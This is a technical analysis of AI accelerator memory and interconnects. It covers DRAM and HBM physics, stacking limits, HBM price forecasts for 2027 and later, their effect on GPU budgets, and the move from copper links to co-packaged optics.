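Besides the capacitor that stores its bit, a DRAM cell has one transistor. To read the bit, the transistor connects the capacitor to a long wire, the bitline, which many cells share. The charge spreads along the wire, and an amplifier at the end detects the small change in voltage. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, give a capacitance of 6 to 7 femtofarads for the cell and more than 30 for the bitline. The share of the cell's voltage that remains is therefore

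6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 30) ≈ 0.18

and less if some of the charge has already leaked away. Because of this leakage, the chip has to read and rewrite every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

A smaller capacitor would hold too little charge for the amplifier to distinguish a one from a zero. Manufacturers have therefore made capacitors narrower but taller. They are now about 1,000 nm high and only tens of nanometers wide, and a freshly written one holds about 40,000 electrons. Etching billions of holes this deep, straight and close together is near the limit of what the equipment can do. A logic transistor only has to switch a current, so it does not need to store a comparable minimum charge.

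DRAM density grew a hundredfold in its fastest decade, but it only doubled in the decade to 2024, which is 7 percent a year. New processes still increase output. In *Memory Mania*, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) estimate that Samsung's newest process, 1c, produces about 70 percent more bits per wafer than 1a, two generations earlier. But they conclude that DRAM prices now depend more on factory capacity than on cheaper technology.

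The past price trend is hard to measure for the same reason. *The Memory Wall* reports that the price per bit fell by a factor of ten over the last decade, but also that 16-gigabit chips cost about $3 per gigabyte both when they were new and eight years later, with a peak of nearly $5 in between. When prices swing this much, an analyst can find a large fall or none by choosing different start and end dates.

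### Stacking dies and widening the interface

HBM uses much the same cells as other DRAM. It gets its capacity from stacking dies and its bandwidth from having many more data connections:

capacity of a stack = number of layers × capacity of a die

bandwidth of a stack = data connections × bits per second per connection ÷ 8

Each stack in Rubin holds 36 GB of memory in 12 layers of 24 gigabits (3 GB) each. According to Business Wire, JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, specified that HBM4 has 2,048 connections, each running at 8 gigabits per second. That gives each stack a bandwidth of about 2 TB/s.

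Stacking adds memory to a chip without making each byte much cheaper, because every layer is another die to pay for. The vertical connections also take up space. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that an ordinary DDR4 die from SK Hynix stores 0.296 gigabits per mm², while an HBM3 die from the same company stores 0.16. Some stacks also fail during assembly. If each bonding step succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of 8-layer stacks work (0.99⁸), but only about 82 percent of 20-layer stacks would (0.99²⁰). TrendForce estimates that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits, according to Sean (2026) in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*.

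Height also limits how many layers a stack can have. The stack has to be as tall as the logic die next to it, and a standard wafer is 775 micrometers thick. JEDEC has already raised its height limit from 720 micrometers to 775. Going beyond 16 layers requires thinner dies or hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly and removes the gaps between dies. Manufacturers have repeatedly postponed hybrid bonding, and SK Hynix now promotes it for HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026).

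Bandwidth has more room to grow than capacity. *The Memory Wall* estimates that the interface of an HBM die passes on only a sixteenth of the data its memory cells could deliver. Designers can increase bandwidth by making the interface wider or faster, without shrinking the capacitors in the cells.

### Generations and roadmaps

The table combines published standards, products and plans. The HBM2 figures come from JEDEC announcements that TechPowerUp reproduced, and the 64 GB limit for HBM4 comes from James (2025). The HBM3E bandwidth comes from Naji's *Total Recall*, a report by the investment bank William Blair. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes the HBM4E stack, and *三星公布下一代存储路线图* (杨宸, 2026) covers Samsung's plan for HBM5. The figures for later generations come from a Korean engineering society's roadmap, as summarized in *"2040년 HBM 36단·낸드 2000단"…메모리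 기술 경쟁 가속* (권, 2026).

| Generation | Date | Capacity or layers per stack | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 (standard) | 2016 | up to 8 GB | 0.26 TB/s |
| HBM2 (revised standard) | 2018 | up to 24 GB | 0.31 TB/s |
| HBM3E | 2024 | up to 36 GB | 1.2–1.3 TB/s |
| HBM4 (standard) | 2025 | up to 64 GB | 2 TB/s |
| HBM4 in Rubin | 2026 | 36 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| HBM4E (SK Hynix) | 2027 | 48 GB | 4 TB/s |
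| HBM5 (Samsung) | about 2028 | 12, 16 or 20 layers | twice HBM4E |
| HBM6 (roadmap) | 2031 | 20–24 layers | 8 TB/s |
| HBM7 (roadmap) | 2034 | 24–28 layers | not given |
| HBM9 (roadmap) | 2040 | 32–36 layers | 128 TB/s |

Samsung plans to double HBM4E's bandwidth to about 8 TB/s in 2028, while the Korean roadmap puts that bandwidth in 2031. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* raises the possibility that Samsung could get there by doubling the number of connections to 4,096.

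The later date is safer for a budget because chips tend to fall short of what memory makers announce. The Korean roadmap lists HBM4 at 3 to 3.6 TB/s, while Rubin gets 2.4 TB/s per stack after Nvidia's cut in October 2026. Going from 2.4 to 8 TB/s by 2031 would require 27 percent growth a year. The 128 TB/s figure for 2040 requires 36 percent growth a year for nine more years and also cooling built into the package, so it is of little use for planning a purchase in 2035.

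### Three different trends

In 2023, Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips had each grown about 19 percent a year, doubling about every four years. Nvidia's leading chips have since improved much faster. The H100 of 2022 has 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, and Rubin has 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s. The table uses the chip prices from earlier chapters, $30,000 for an H100 and $60,000 for a Rubin GPU with its memory, without adjusting for inflation.

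| Nvidia's leading GPU, 2022 to 2026 | Total factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per chip | 3.6 | 38% |
| Bandwidth per chip | 5.7 | 55% |
| Capacity per dollar of chip price | 1.8 | 16% |
| Bandwidth per dollar of chip price | 2.9 | 30% |

Part of the growth per chip came from larger packages. The H100 has five stacks and Rubin has eight, which accounts for a factor of 1.6 in both capacity and bandwidth. The rest came from better stacks, each with 2.25 times the capacity and 3.6 times the bandwidth. A forecaster who extends the growth per chip to 2030 is therefore also assuming that packages will keep getting larger and more expensive.

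The growth per dollar is faster than the 8 to 9 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured through 2025. But the trend is weak because it is based on only two chips, and Rubin's $60,000 price includes memory at mid-2026 prices. If Rubin's price rose to $92,000, the top of the range calculated below, its capacity per dollar would be only 18 percent higher than the H100's, or 4 percent a year.

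Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips of each type shipped by that type's bandwidth and found that total HBM bandwidth grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Most of that growth came from companies buying more chips, so the figure measures how much memory the industry needs, and a buyer with a fixed budget can't use it as a rate of improvement.

### The price rise of 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

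The price of ordinary DRAM rose first. According to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), TrendForce put the rise in server DRAM contract prices at 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and about 270 percent in 2026, a combined factor of 1.64 × 3.7 ≈ 6.1. Server SSD prices rose by a factor of 4.5 over the same period. The contract price of HBM4 didn't change between the first and last quarters of 2026.

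HBM is now catching up. Memory is usually priced per gigabit, so the price per gigabyte is eight times as high. A 36 GB stack holds 288 gigabits.

| TrendForce, November 2026 | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte | 36 GB stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HBM, 2026 average | $1.67 | $13.40 | $481 |
| All HBM, 2027 average | $3.70 | $29.60 | $1,066 |
| HBM4, 2026 | at least $2.05 | $16.40 | $590 |
| HBM4, 2027 | $3.00–5.50 | $24–44 | $864–1,584 |

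The average HBM price is forecast to rise by 122 percent from 2026 to 2027. In late September, TrendForce had forecast 121 percent, up from its earlier estimate, as 박 (2026) reports in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Nearly all of the rise comes from higher prices for individual products, and little from the growth of HBM4's share of shipments from 31 to 51 percent. If HBM4 costs $2.05 and the 2026 average is $1.67, older HBM must cost about $1.50. At those prices, the 2027 mix would average $1.78, only 7 percent more than in 2026.

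HBM has to become more expensive because it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. Hart (2026) reports in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* that HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much per bit as server DRAM, and that TrendForce expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. A wafer of HBM yields a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so at that ratio a manufacturer earns more per wafer from ordinary DRAM. To match that revenue, HBM would have to become 1.5 to 4 times as expensive, a range that includes TrendForce's factor of 2.2.

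Contract talks in the autumn of 2026 pointed the same way. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*, cites an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities who put Samsung's HBM4 contracts at about $4 to nearly $5 per gigabit, above the market expectation of $3.50. Some of SK Hynix's contracts were in the low $3 range. Neither company has confirmed these prices. Bernstein's forecast of $53 per gigabyte, from the chapter on pricing, equals $6.60 per gigabit, above TrendForce's whole range. A budget for 2027 should use $24 to $44 per gigabyte and treat $53 as a pessimistic case.

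### Forecasts for 2028 and later

TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. The quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) compound to a rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year.

Forecasts that memory prices will fall depend on new factories. The research firm Counterpoint expects DRAM and flash memory prices to fall by 20 to 30 percent in 2028, 황 (2026) reports in *"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어"*. It expects new factories to add supply that year while large technology companies, which already put more than 80 percent of their operating cash flow into capital spending, stop increasing that spending. An analyst at Omdia, another research firm, expects HBM prices to be falling by 2030, after new factories open in 2028 and 2029, 황 (2026) reports in *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수"*.

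If server DRAM follows these forecasts, it will still cost about five times as much at the end of 2028 as in mid-2025, even after a price fall of 20 to 30 percent.

Memory prices have fallen more steeply in the past. *Memory Mania* describes booms that mostly ended within one or two years, when factories planned while prices were high all began production. DRAM prices fell by more than 60 percent in 1995–96, and the price of one type fell by 46 percent within months in 2010. By the time prices fall, manufacturers have already paid for their factories, so they keep producing as long as the price covers their running costs. *Memory Mania* predicts that the current boom will be larger and last longer, because only three or four significant suppliers remain, compared with about 20 in the mid-1990s, and because shrinking memory cells no longer adds much supply.

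Long contracts may also delay any price relief for buyers of AI chips. According to Sean, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly for multi-year memory supply. If market prices for memory fall in 2028, Nvidia may still be paying the prices it agreed to in 2026.

### TrendForce's 68 percent

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory will make up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 50 percent. These shares count flash storage as well as DRAM, but they are shares of all capital spending, including buildings, power equipment and processors.

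If total spending in 2026 is 100, memory accounts for 47 and everything else for 53. In 2027 the total is 150, with 102 for memory and 48 for everything else. Spending on everything except memory would therefore fall by 9 percent, in a year when TrendForce itself expects AI chip shipments to grow by 54 percent. The cloud companies would have to spend about 40 percent less per AI chip on processors, networks and buildings combined.

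The growth in memory spending is plausible by itself. Spending rises by a factor of 102 ÷ 47 ≈ 2.2, and TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27 percent, so the average price would have to rise by about 71 percent. That is between the forecast price increases for ordinary DRAM and HBM. The error is therefore more likely to be in the starting level of 47 percent.

Estimates that add up the parts of a system put memory's share of the cost far below 68 percent. In Bernstein's estimate, which uses a high HBM price for 2027, memory and storage make up $3.2 million of the $13.3 million all-in cost of a Vera Rubin rack, or 24 percent. Land, buildings and site equipment make up 32 percent of the cost of the data center. If memory made up the other 68 percent, nothing would remain for GPUs, CPUs or the network. Castellano cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that memory will exceed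 30 percent of the cost of Nvidia's systems by the end of 2026 and 40 percent during 2027. That forecast leaves out the building, and including it would lower memory's share further.

TrendForce's 68 percent figure doesn't belong in the budget equation. A share of 25 to 40 percent, depending on whether the total includes the building, fits the known prices better. TrendForce may be dividing the value of all server memory, whoever buys it, by the spending of a few large companies.

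### Separating cost from scarcity

A forecaster who extends the price rise of 2026 and 2027 to 2030 would get absurdly expensive memory, and one who ignores it would start from a price that buyers can no longer get. It is better to split the price into a production cost, which changes slowly, and a scarcity factor, which goes up and down:

*p*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) × *c* (1 − *d*)<sup>*t* − 2026</sup> ÷ (1 − *m*)

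Here *c* is the production cost per gigabyte in 2026, *d* its annual decline, and *m* the manufacturer's gross margin in a normal year. The scarcity factor *s* is 1 when the market is in balance, higher in a shortage and lower in a glut.

Naji estimates that HBM earns gross margins of 55 to 65 percent, compared with 25 to 45 percent for DRAM in the past. At a margin of 60 percent, HBM4 sold for $16.40 per gigabyte costs about $6.60 to make. At a normal margin of 35 percent it would sell for $10.10, so the scarcity factor in 2026 is 16.40 ÷ 10.10 ≈ 1.6. If density doubles every ten years and the cost of a wafer stays the same in constant dollars, the production cost per gigabyte falls by 6.7 percent a year. At $34 per gigabyte, the middle of TrendForce's range for 2027, the scarcity factor would then be 3.6 and the manufacturer's margin 82 percent.

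Part of the increase may be a real rise in cost. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, lists HBM4's higher production costs among the reasons for it, and Naji's margins may fit older HBM better. Even so, varying the margin between 55 and 65 percent changes the estimated cost by only about 13 percent in either direction, which is small next to the effect of the scarcity factor:

| Market for HBM in 2030 | Scarcity factor | Price per GB (2026 dollars) | Gigabytes per dollar, relative to 2026 |
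|---|---|---|---|
| Glut, with sales at production cost | 0.65 | $5 | 3.3 |
| Normal margin | 1 | $8 | 2.1 |
| As scarce as in 2026 | 1.6 | $12 | 1.3 |
| As scarce as forecast for 2027 | 3.6 | $28 | 0.6 |

A reasonable central estimate for the price of HBM in 2030 is about $12 per gigabyte. A decline like that of 1995–96 would bring the 2027 price of $34 down to about $14, and if HBM prices start falling when Omdia expects, they will have little time to return fully to normal by 2030. For 2035, a normal margin is a better assumption, since no memory shortage so far has lasted that long. Production costs would by then be 46 percent lower than in 2026, and HBM would sell for about $5.40 per gigabyte.

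### What the buyer pays

Memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. If its price rises by 121 percent, the component cost rises by 0.63 × 1.21 ≈ 76 percent. The table shows the two responses from the chapter on pricing for components that cost $100 and a gross margin of 75 percent.

| | Before | Designer keeps its margin in dollars | Designer keeps its margin in percent |
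|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $63 | $139 | $139 |
| Other components | $37 | $37 | $37 |
| Designer's margin | $300 | $300 | $529 |
| Price of the chip | $400 | $476 | $705 |
| Increase | | 19% | 76% |

In the middle column, the designer's gross margin falls from 75 to 63 percent. At a margin of 72.5 percent, the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast for the year ahead, the price would be $641, an increase of 60 percent. This estimate is probably too high for Nvidia as a whole, because it also sells products with less memory and buys some memory at prices agreed earlier. *記憶體合約價飆升 預估明年占主要CSP資本支出比重高達68%* (高, 2026) reports TrendForce's view that expensive memory gives Nvidia a reasonable justification for raising prices.

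For a Rubin GPU, the rise from $16.40 to $24–44 per gigabyte adds $2,200 to $7,900 to the cost of its 288 GB. If Nvidia adds a 75 percent margin, the buyer pays $8,800 to $31,800 more. The budget of $10 billion, which buys 60,000 GPUs at the 2026 all-in cost of $167,000, would then buy:

| HBM4 price in 2027 | Nvidia passes on only the extra cost | Nvidia keeps a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $24 per GB | 59,100 GPUs | 56,900 GPUs |
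| $44 per GB | 57,200 GPUs | 50,300 GPUs |

Doubling HBM prices raises the buyer's cost for the system by 1 to 16 percent, and Nvidia's pricing matters as much as the price of memory. If CPU memory prices follow TrendForce's forecast for ordinary DRAM and rise by 19 percent in 2027, that adds a further $2,100 to the cost of each GPU's share of the rack.

### Fitting less memory

The quickest response is to buy less memory per chip. According to 박, designers are considering HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12, and TrendForce now expects 8-layer stacks to overtake 12-layer ones in the second half of 2027. An 8-layer stack holds 24 GB instead of 36 and costs 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte, because the base die, the logic die at the bottom of every stack, serves fewer layers.

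A memory stack's bandwidth depends on its interface, so a stack with fewer layers can have the same bandwidth. The HBM2 standard already allowed full bandwidth with two, four or eight layers. If the same holds for HBM4, a Rubin GPU with 8-layer stacks would have 192 GB and still reach 19.2 TB/s. If this memory cost 15 percent more per gigabyte, it would cost 24 × 1.15 ÷ 36 ≈ 77 percent as much as memory in 12-layer stacks. The buyer would get 30 percent more bandwidth and 13 percent less capacity per dollar spent on memory. The 8-layer stacks would suit a model that fits in 192 GB, but they would be a poor choice for long conversations, which need room for large key-value caches.

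Published product plans are a risky basis for projecting memory capacity. In 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall* listed Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, with 1,024 GB of high-bandwidth memory. By August 2026, TrendForce was reporting that Nvidia might reduce that amount.

Software can reduce the need for memory too. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the space they take up and the bytes the chip reads for each token, though developers can repeat this kind of halving only once or twice. *Scaling the Memory Wall* argues that developers drop such savings as soon as chips have more memory, and build larger models to fill it. High memory prices should encourage them to keep using these savings. At 8 bits, memory relative to compute has already fallen from 40 GB per PFLOP/s on the H100 to 16 on Rubin, but at 16 bits it has hardly changed, falling from 81 to 72 GB.

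### Memory on the logic die

Some designs avoid HBM by keeping the model in SRAM on the logic die. Groq's inference chip reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s, nearly eight times Rubin's memory bandwidth. But even an 800 mm² die with nothing but SRAM would hold only 3.8 GB at the 38.1 million bits per mm² that TSMC reports for N2. A 100 GB model would need at least 27 such dies, and matching Rubin's 288 GB would take 76.

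*The Memory Wall* put the price of SRAM per byte at 100 or more times that of DRAM, but the gap has narrowed. With N2 wafers at $22,000 to $30,000 and a 60 percent yield, a die costs $590 to $810, or about $155 to $210 per gigabyte of SRAM. That is 9 to 13 times the 2026 price of HBM4 and roughly 4 to 9 times the price forecast for 2027. The comparison understates the cost of SRAM because it leaves out the arithmetic circuits, the links between dies and the designer's margin. SRAM-based chips make sense for buyers who will pay for very fast answers, but they can't replace HBM for buyers who need a lot of capacity on a limited budget.

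Another proposal, which 高 lists among the possible responses to expensive memory, is to build a fixed model into the circuits of a chip. The chip would no longer have to read the weights from memory. It would still need memory for the key-value cache, and the owner would have to buy a new chip for every new model.

### New kinds of memory

A new DRAM cell design could make production costs start falling again. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of *F*², where *F* is the width of the smallest feature. DRAM has used 6*F*² cells since 2007. A 4*F*² cell, whose transistor stands upright under the capacitor, takes up two-thirds of the area, so at best 1.5 times as many cells would fit on a chip of the same size. The real gain would be smaller because the circuits around the cells also take up space.

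The Chinese manufacturer CXMT says it will present server memory with 4*F*² cells before the end of 2026. Yang Jun-mo, a researcher at Korea's National NanoFab Center who presented part of the Korean roadmap, expects mass production to come at least 18 months after the first samples. He also doubts that CXMT can easily raise its yield above 85 percent.

3D DRAM stacks memory cells within one die, so density could grow without smaller capacitors. In the Korean roadmap, it arrives in the mid-2030s, and manufacturers may skip 4*F*² entirely. A projection for 2030 should leave 3D DRAM out. It justifies widening the range for 2035 toward cheaper memory, but the first factories would only just be starting up, and new memory processes begin with low yields.

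Samsung's zHBM, due after 2029, would put the memory on top of the processor instead of beside it. Samsung is aiming for eight times the performance of HBM4E. Stacking would raise bandwidth, but zHBM still uses DRAM dies, and the processor's heat would have to pass through or around them. Samsung also plans to send out samples in 2028 of zNAND-O, a fast flash memory with ten times the density of DRAM. Flash could hold the weights, which don't change while a model is running, and leave the HBM for the key-value cache.

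Magnetic and ferroelectric memories have matched the density of DRAM in laboratory demonstrations. *The Memory Wall* found that none of them was ready to compete, mostly because they cost too much or wear out. So through 2030, more bandwidth is likely to come from wider and faster HBM, and cheaper capacity from new DRAM factories.

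## Projecting links between chips and the move to photonics

Large models run on many chips at once, so a chip often needs data from another chip's memory. The links between chips are much slower than memory. Nvidia has made the fastest links on its leading GPUs about 35 percent faster each year since 2016. But copper cables work over shorter distances as link speeds rise, and optical links cost more. At 2026 prices, replacing the copper links in a Rubin rack with optical ones would add roughly 6 to 13 percent to the all-in cost.

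### From memory to the next rack

A chip that fetches data uses only one direction of a link, so the table halves the two-way link figures on NVIDIA's Rubin specification page.

| Where a Rubin GPU's data is | Bandwidth, one way | Time to fetch 100 GB | 8-bit operations per byte for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own HBM | 19.2 TB/s | 5.2 ms | 911 |
| Another GPU in the rack (scale-up) | 1.5 TB/s | 67 ms | 11,700 |
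| A GPU in another rack (scale-out) | 0.225 TB/s | 444 ms | 77,800 |

Fetching data from another rack takes 85 times as long as reading it from the chip's own memory. Developers therefore split a model so that the chips exchanging the most data are in the same scale-up group. The size of that group, 72 GPUs for Rubin, matters as much as the bandwidth, but the budget equation has no term for it, so a projection has to state it separately.

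### Why copper loses reach

An electrical signal loses the same share of its power in every meter of cable. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), where 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power and 20 dB a hundredth. A receiver can recover a signal only up to a certain total loss, so

reach ≈ tolerable loss ÷ loss per meter

Higher data rates need higher frequencies, at which the current flows in a thinner layer of the wire and the insulation absorbs more energy. The loss from the first effect grows with the square root of the frequency and the loss from the second with the frequency itself, so doubling a wire's data rate shortens its reach by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Connectors and circuit boards also lose more at higher frequencies, which leaves the cable a smaller share of the loss the link can tolerate. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and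 colleagues, 2026) puts the reach of passive copper at about 1 meter at 224 Gb/s per lane and tens of centimeters at 448 Gb/s. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives at most two meters at today's speeds.

Most of Nvidia's gains in link bandwidth have come from faster lanes. According to Patel and colleagues, NVLink went from 32 lanes in its first generation to only 36 in its fifth, while the speed of each lane rose from 20 to 200 Gb/s. For Rubin, Nvidia kept the lane speed and made each wire carry data in both directions at once. It first announced twice Blackwell's bandwidth, but the cut of October 2026 reduced the gain to a factor of 1.67.

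The remaining options all have drawbacks. Current links use four voltage levels, which encode two bits per symbol. With six or eight levels, a wire would need fewer symbols per second to carry the same data, but noise could more easily turn one level into another. Amplifier chips along the cable extend its reach but use power. Co-packaged copper, in which cables attach directly to the chip package, avoids the losses of the circuit board, and Patel and colleagues think it could make 448 Gb/s practical within a rack. None of these options would carry full-speed links across a room.

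This is why Nvidia packs its scale-up groups so tightly. Its Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra is designed to hold 144 GPU packages, which makes power delivery and cooling harder.

### How optical links work

In an optical link, a laser produces a steady beam, and a modulator switches or dims the beam to encode the bits. A glass fiber carries the light to a photodetector, which turns it back into an electrical signal. The fiber loses so little light that a link can be hundreds of meters long. Designs differ in how far the data travels as electricity before it is converted to light.

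The standard product is the pluggable module, or transceiver, which sits in a socket at the front of a switch or server, 15 to 30 cm of wiring away from the chip. The signal degrades so much over that distance that each module contains a processor to restore it. Patel and colleagues estimate that this processor accounts for about half of a module's power use and 20 to 30 percent of its component cost.

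Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the modulators and detectors, together called an optical engine, in the same package as the switch chip or accelerator, which shortens the electrical path to millimeters. NVIDIA says this cuts the loss from 22 dB to about 4 dB, so 40 percent of the signal's power arrives instead of 0.6 percent. The processor that restores the signal is then unnecessary. The lasers usually stay outside the package in replaceable modules because they fail most often.

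Photonic interposers build light channels into the layer underneath the chips. In Passage, a platform from the start-up Lightmatter, the processor sits on top of a photonic chip, so data can leave from anywhere under the processor instead of only at its edge. *Panel-Scale Reconfigurable Photonic Interconnects for Scalable AI Computation* (Hsueh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a glass interposer half a meter wide. Its links would be more than 500 mm long, while the electrical links in the paper's comparison reach at most 50 mm. Two connections that share a light channel would have to take turns. The design is still a proposal, and some of its components are under development.

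The table compares the options. Most of the figures come from Patel and colleagues. Those for copper and the interposer come from Madhavan and colleagues, who took the interposer figures from Lightmatter. One picojoule (pJ) per bit equals one watt per terabit per second.

| | Copper cable | Pluggable module | Co-packaged optics | Photonic interposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | On sale | On sale | On sale in switches | Vendor designs, prototypes |
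| Energy per bit | about 5 pJ | 19–21 pJ | 5–7 pJ | 4.3 pJ (claimed) |
| Cost per Gb/s | not given | $0.63 | $0.31 in parts, about $0.74 with margin | not given |
| Mean time between failures | not given | 0.5–1 million hours | 2.6 million hours | not given |

The energy figures for pluggable modules and CPO leave out the circuits that drive the signal out of the chip, while the other two include them. Still, CPO's advantage over pluggable modules is well supported. Meta measured 15 W for an 800 Gb/s pluggable module and 5.4 W for the same bandwidth in a Broadcom CPO switch, a factor of 2.8. Nvidia claimed a factor of 3.5 when it announced its switches and now advertises a factor of five.

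CPO isn't cheaper for buyers yet. The optical engines for a 115 Tb/s Nvidia switch cost about $36,000, half as much as the equivalent generic modules. But if the switch maker adds a gross margin of 60 percent, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000, compared with $72,000 for the modules. Buyers can also make the many module makers compete on price, which they can't do with the few switch makers.

Meta tested 15 Broadcom switches with co-packaged optics (CPO) in a laboratory for about 11 months. CPO lasted 2.6 to 5 times as long between failures as pluggable modules, whereas NVIDIA claims ten times as long between incidents. A technician can replace a failed module in minutes, but if a fault inside a CPO switch can't be repaired on site, it disables 64 ports of 800 Gb/s at once. Patel and colleagues consider the results encouraging but too limited to justify spending billions of dollars.

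### Bandwidth per millimeter

Data leaves an ordinary chip at its edge, so designers also compare links by how many terabits per second fit through each millimeter of edge. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) stresses that this figure applies to the edge of the chip or optical engine, not to the connectors on the front of the box.

If Rubin's two dies are 800 mm² squares placed side by side, their outer edge is about 170 mm long. Averaged over that length, NVLink carries 0.14 Tb/s per millimeter and HBM carries 0.9. Memory already takes up much of the edge, so Nvidia can't simply add more NVLink lanes. CPO helps because circuits that drive a signal only a few millimeters take up less room, whereas with pluggable modules the data still leaves the chip through the same electrical circuits.

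Lightmatter claims more than 64 Tb/s per GPU for Passage, which works out to 0.38 Tb/s per millimeter of Rubin's edge, or 2.7 times NVLink. The fibers could carry far more. Madhavan and colleagues assume 1.79 Tb/s per fiber and a spacing of 0.127 mm, which gives 14 Tb/s per millimeter, compared with about 0.4 for copper pairs at their normal spacing. These densities are for the cables alone, and a chip also has to produce and receive the data.

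### Trends and dates

The table shows the bandwidth per GPU, with both directions added together. The scale-up figures before Rubin come from NVIDIA's NVLink page.

| Nvidia GPU | Scale-up (TB/s) | Scale-out (TB/s) | Largest scale-up group |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 |
| GB200 (2024) | 1.8 | 0.1 | 72 |
| GB300 (2025) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 72 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3.0 | 0.45 | 72 |
| Growth per year, 2022–2026 | 35% | 46% | |
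| The same per dollar of chip price | 14% | 22% | |

The scale-up rate looks stable, because NVLink bandwidth also grew 35 percent a year between its first generation in 2016 and Blackwell in 2024. The last row is the weaker result because it relies on the same two chip prices as the memory trends in the previous chapter and leaves out the switches and cables.

Nvidia's plans for the next few years are somewhat more ambitious. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that scale-up bandwidth per rack will rise from about 130 TB/s for Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s for Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. A rack with 144 GPUs would then provide about 7 TB/s to each GPU. Bandwidth per GPU would have grown by 40 percent a year since Blackwell, and most of the rest of the increase per rack would come from fitting more GPUs into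 it.

Photonics has reached scale-out switches first. In March 2025, Nvidia announced CPO switches for InfiniBand and Ethernet, the two common standards for scale-out networks. It planned to sell the InfiniBand version in early 2026 and the Ethernet version in the second half of that year. According to *Spectrum-X Photonics*, the cloud company Lambda was among the first to put the InfiniBand version into production, in June 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, describes the resulting cluster in Quebec, which the companies call the first large-scale use of CPO for production AI work. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* names a supplier for each stage of the Ethernet version's production. Broadcom's Bailly switches were also in volume production by July 2026, according to a TrendForce study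 summarized in Electronics360's *CPO switch production ramps up by Nvidia and Broadcom* (2026).

Scale-up links will take longer. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to stay with copper for Rubin Ultra in 2027 because suppliers couldn't yet deliver tens of millions of optical connections. They expected it to adopt CPO with Feynman. Celestial AI, a start-up that the chip company Marvell bought in early 2026, had estimated that its sales could reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues attribute this mainly to links for Amazon's Trainium 4. The start-ups Ayar Labs and Lightmatter are also developing optical links for processor packages, but a budget should include a start-up's links only after an accelerator maker has announced a chip that uses them.

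Optics on the interposer are further from deployment. *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* (Liang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia showed a prototype with the optical engine on the same silicon interposer as the processors. A projection for 2030 can assume co-packaged optics (CPO) in some scale-up networks, but it shouldn't depend on optics being on the interposer.

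Pluggable modules will remain common. TrendForce forecasts that co-packaged optics (CPO) could reach 35 percent of optical modules in AI data centers by 2030, according to I-Connect007. Large scale-up groups can be built without CPO. Google's pods of up to 9,600 TPUs already span many racks, though it has traditionally connected each training chip to a few neighbors rather than to every other chip in the pod.

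### Budgeting for the scale-out network

A simple formula gives the cost of a network:

cost = chips × link bandwidth per chip × switch tiers × cost per Gb/s and tier

A tier is a layer of switches. Chips connect to switches in the first tier, which connect to switches in the second, and so on. With *k* ports per switch and *L* tiers, a network that gives every chip its full bandwidth can connect at most

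2 × (*k* ÷ 2)<sup>*L*</sup> chips

A network of 144-port switches can connect 10,368 chips with two tiers and about 746,000 with three. With 512-port switches, two tiers can connect 131,072 chips, so connecting 100,000 chips requires either a third tier or switches with more ports. A chip that needs more bandwidth than one port provides connects to several such networks in parallel.

Every tier adds a set of links, and every link has a transceiver at each end. That makes 2*L* transceivers for each unit of chip bandwidth, all but one of which plug into a switch:

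cost per Gb/s of chip bandwidth = 2*L* × transceiver + (2*L* − 1) × switch port

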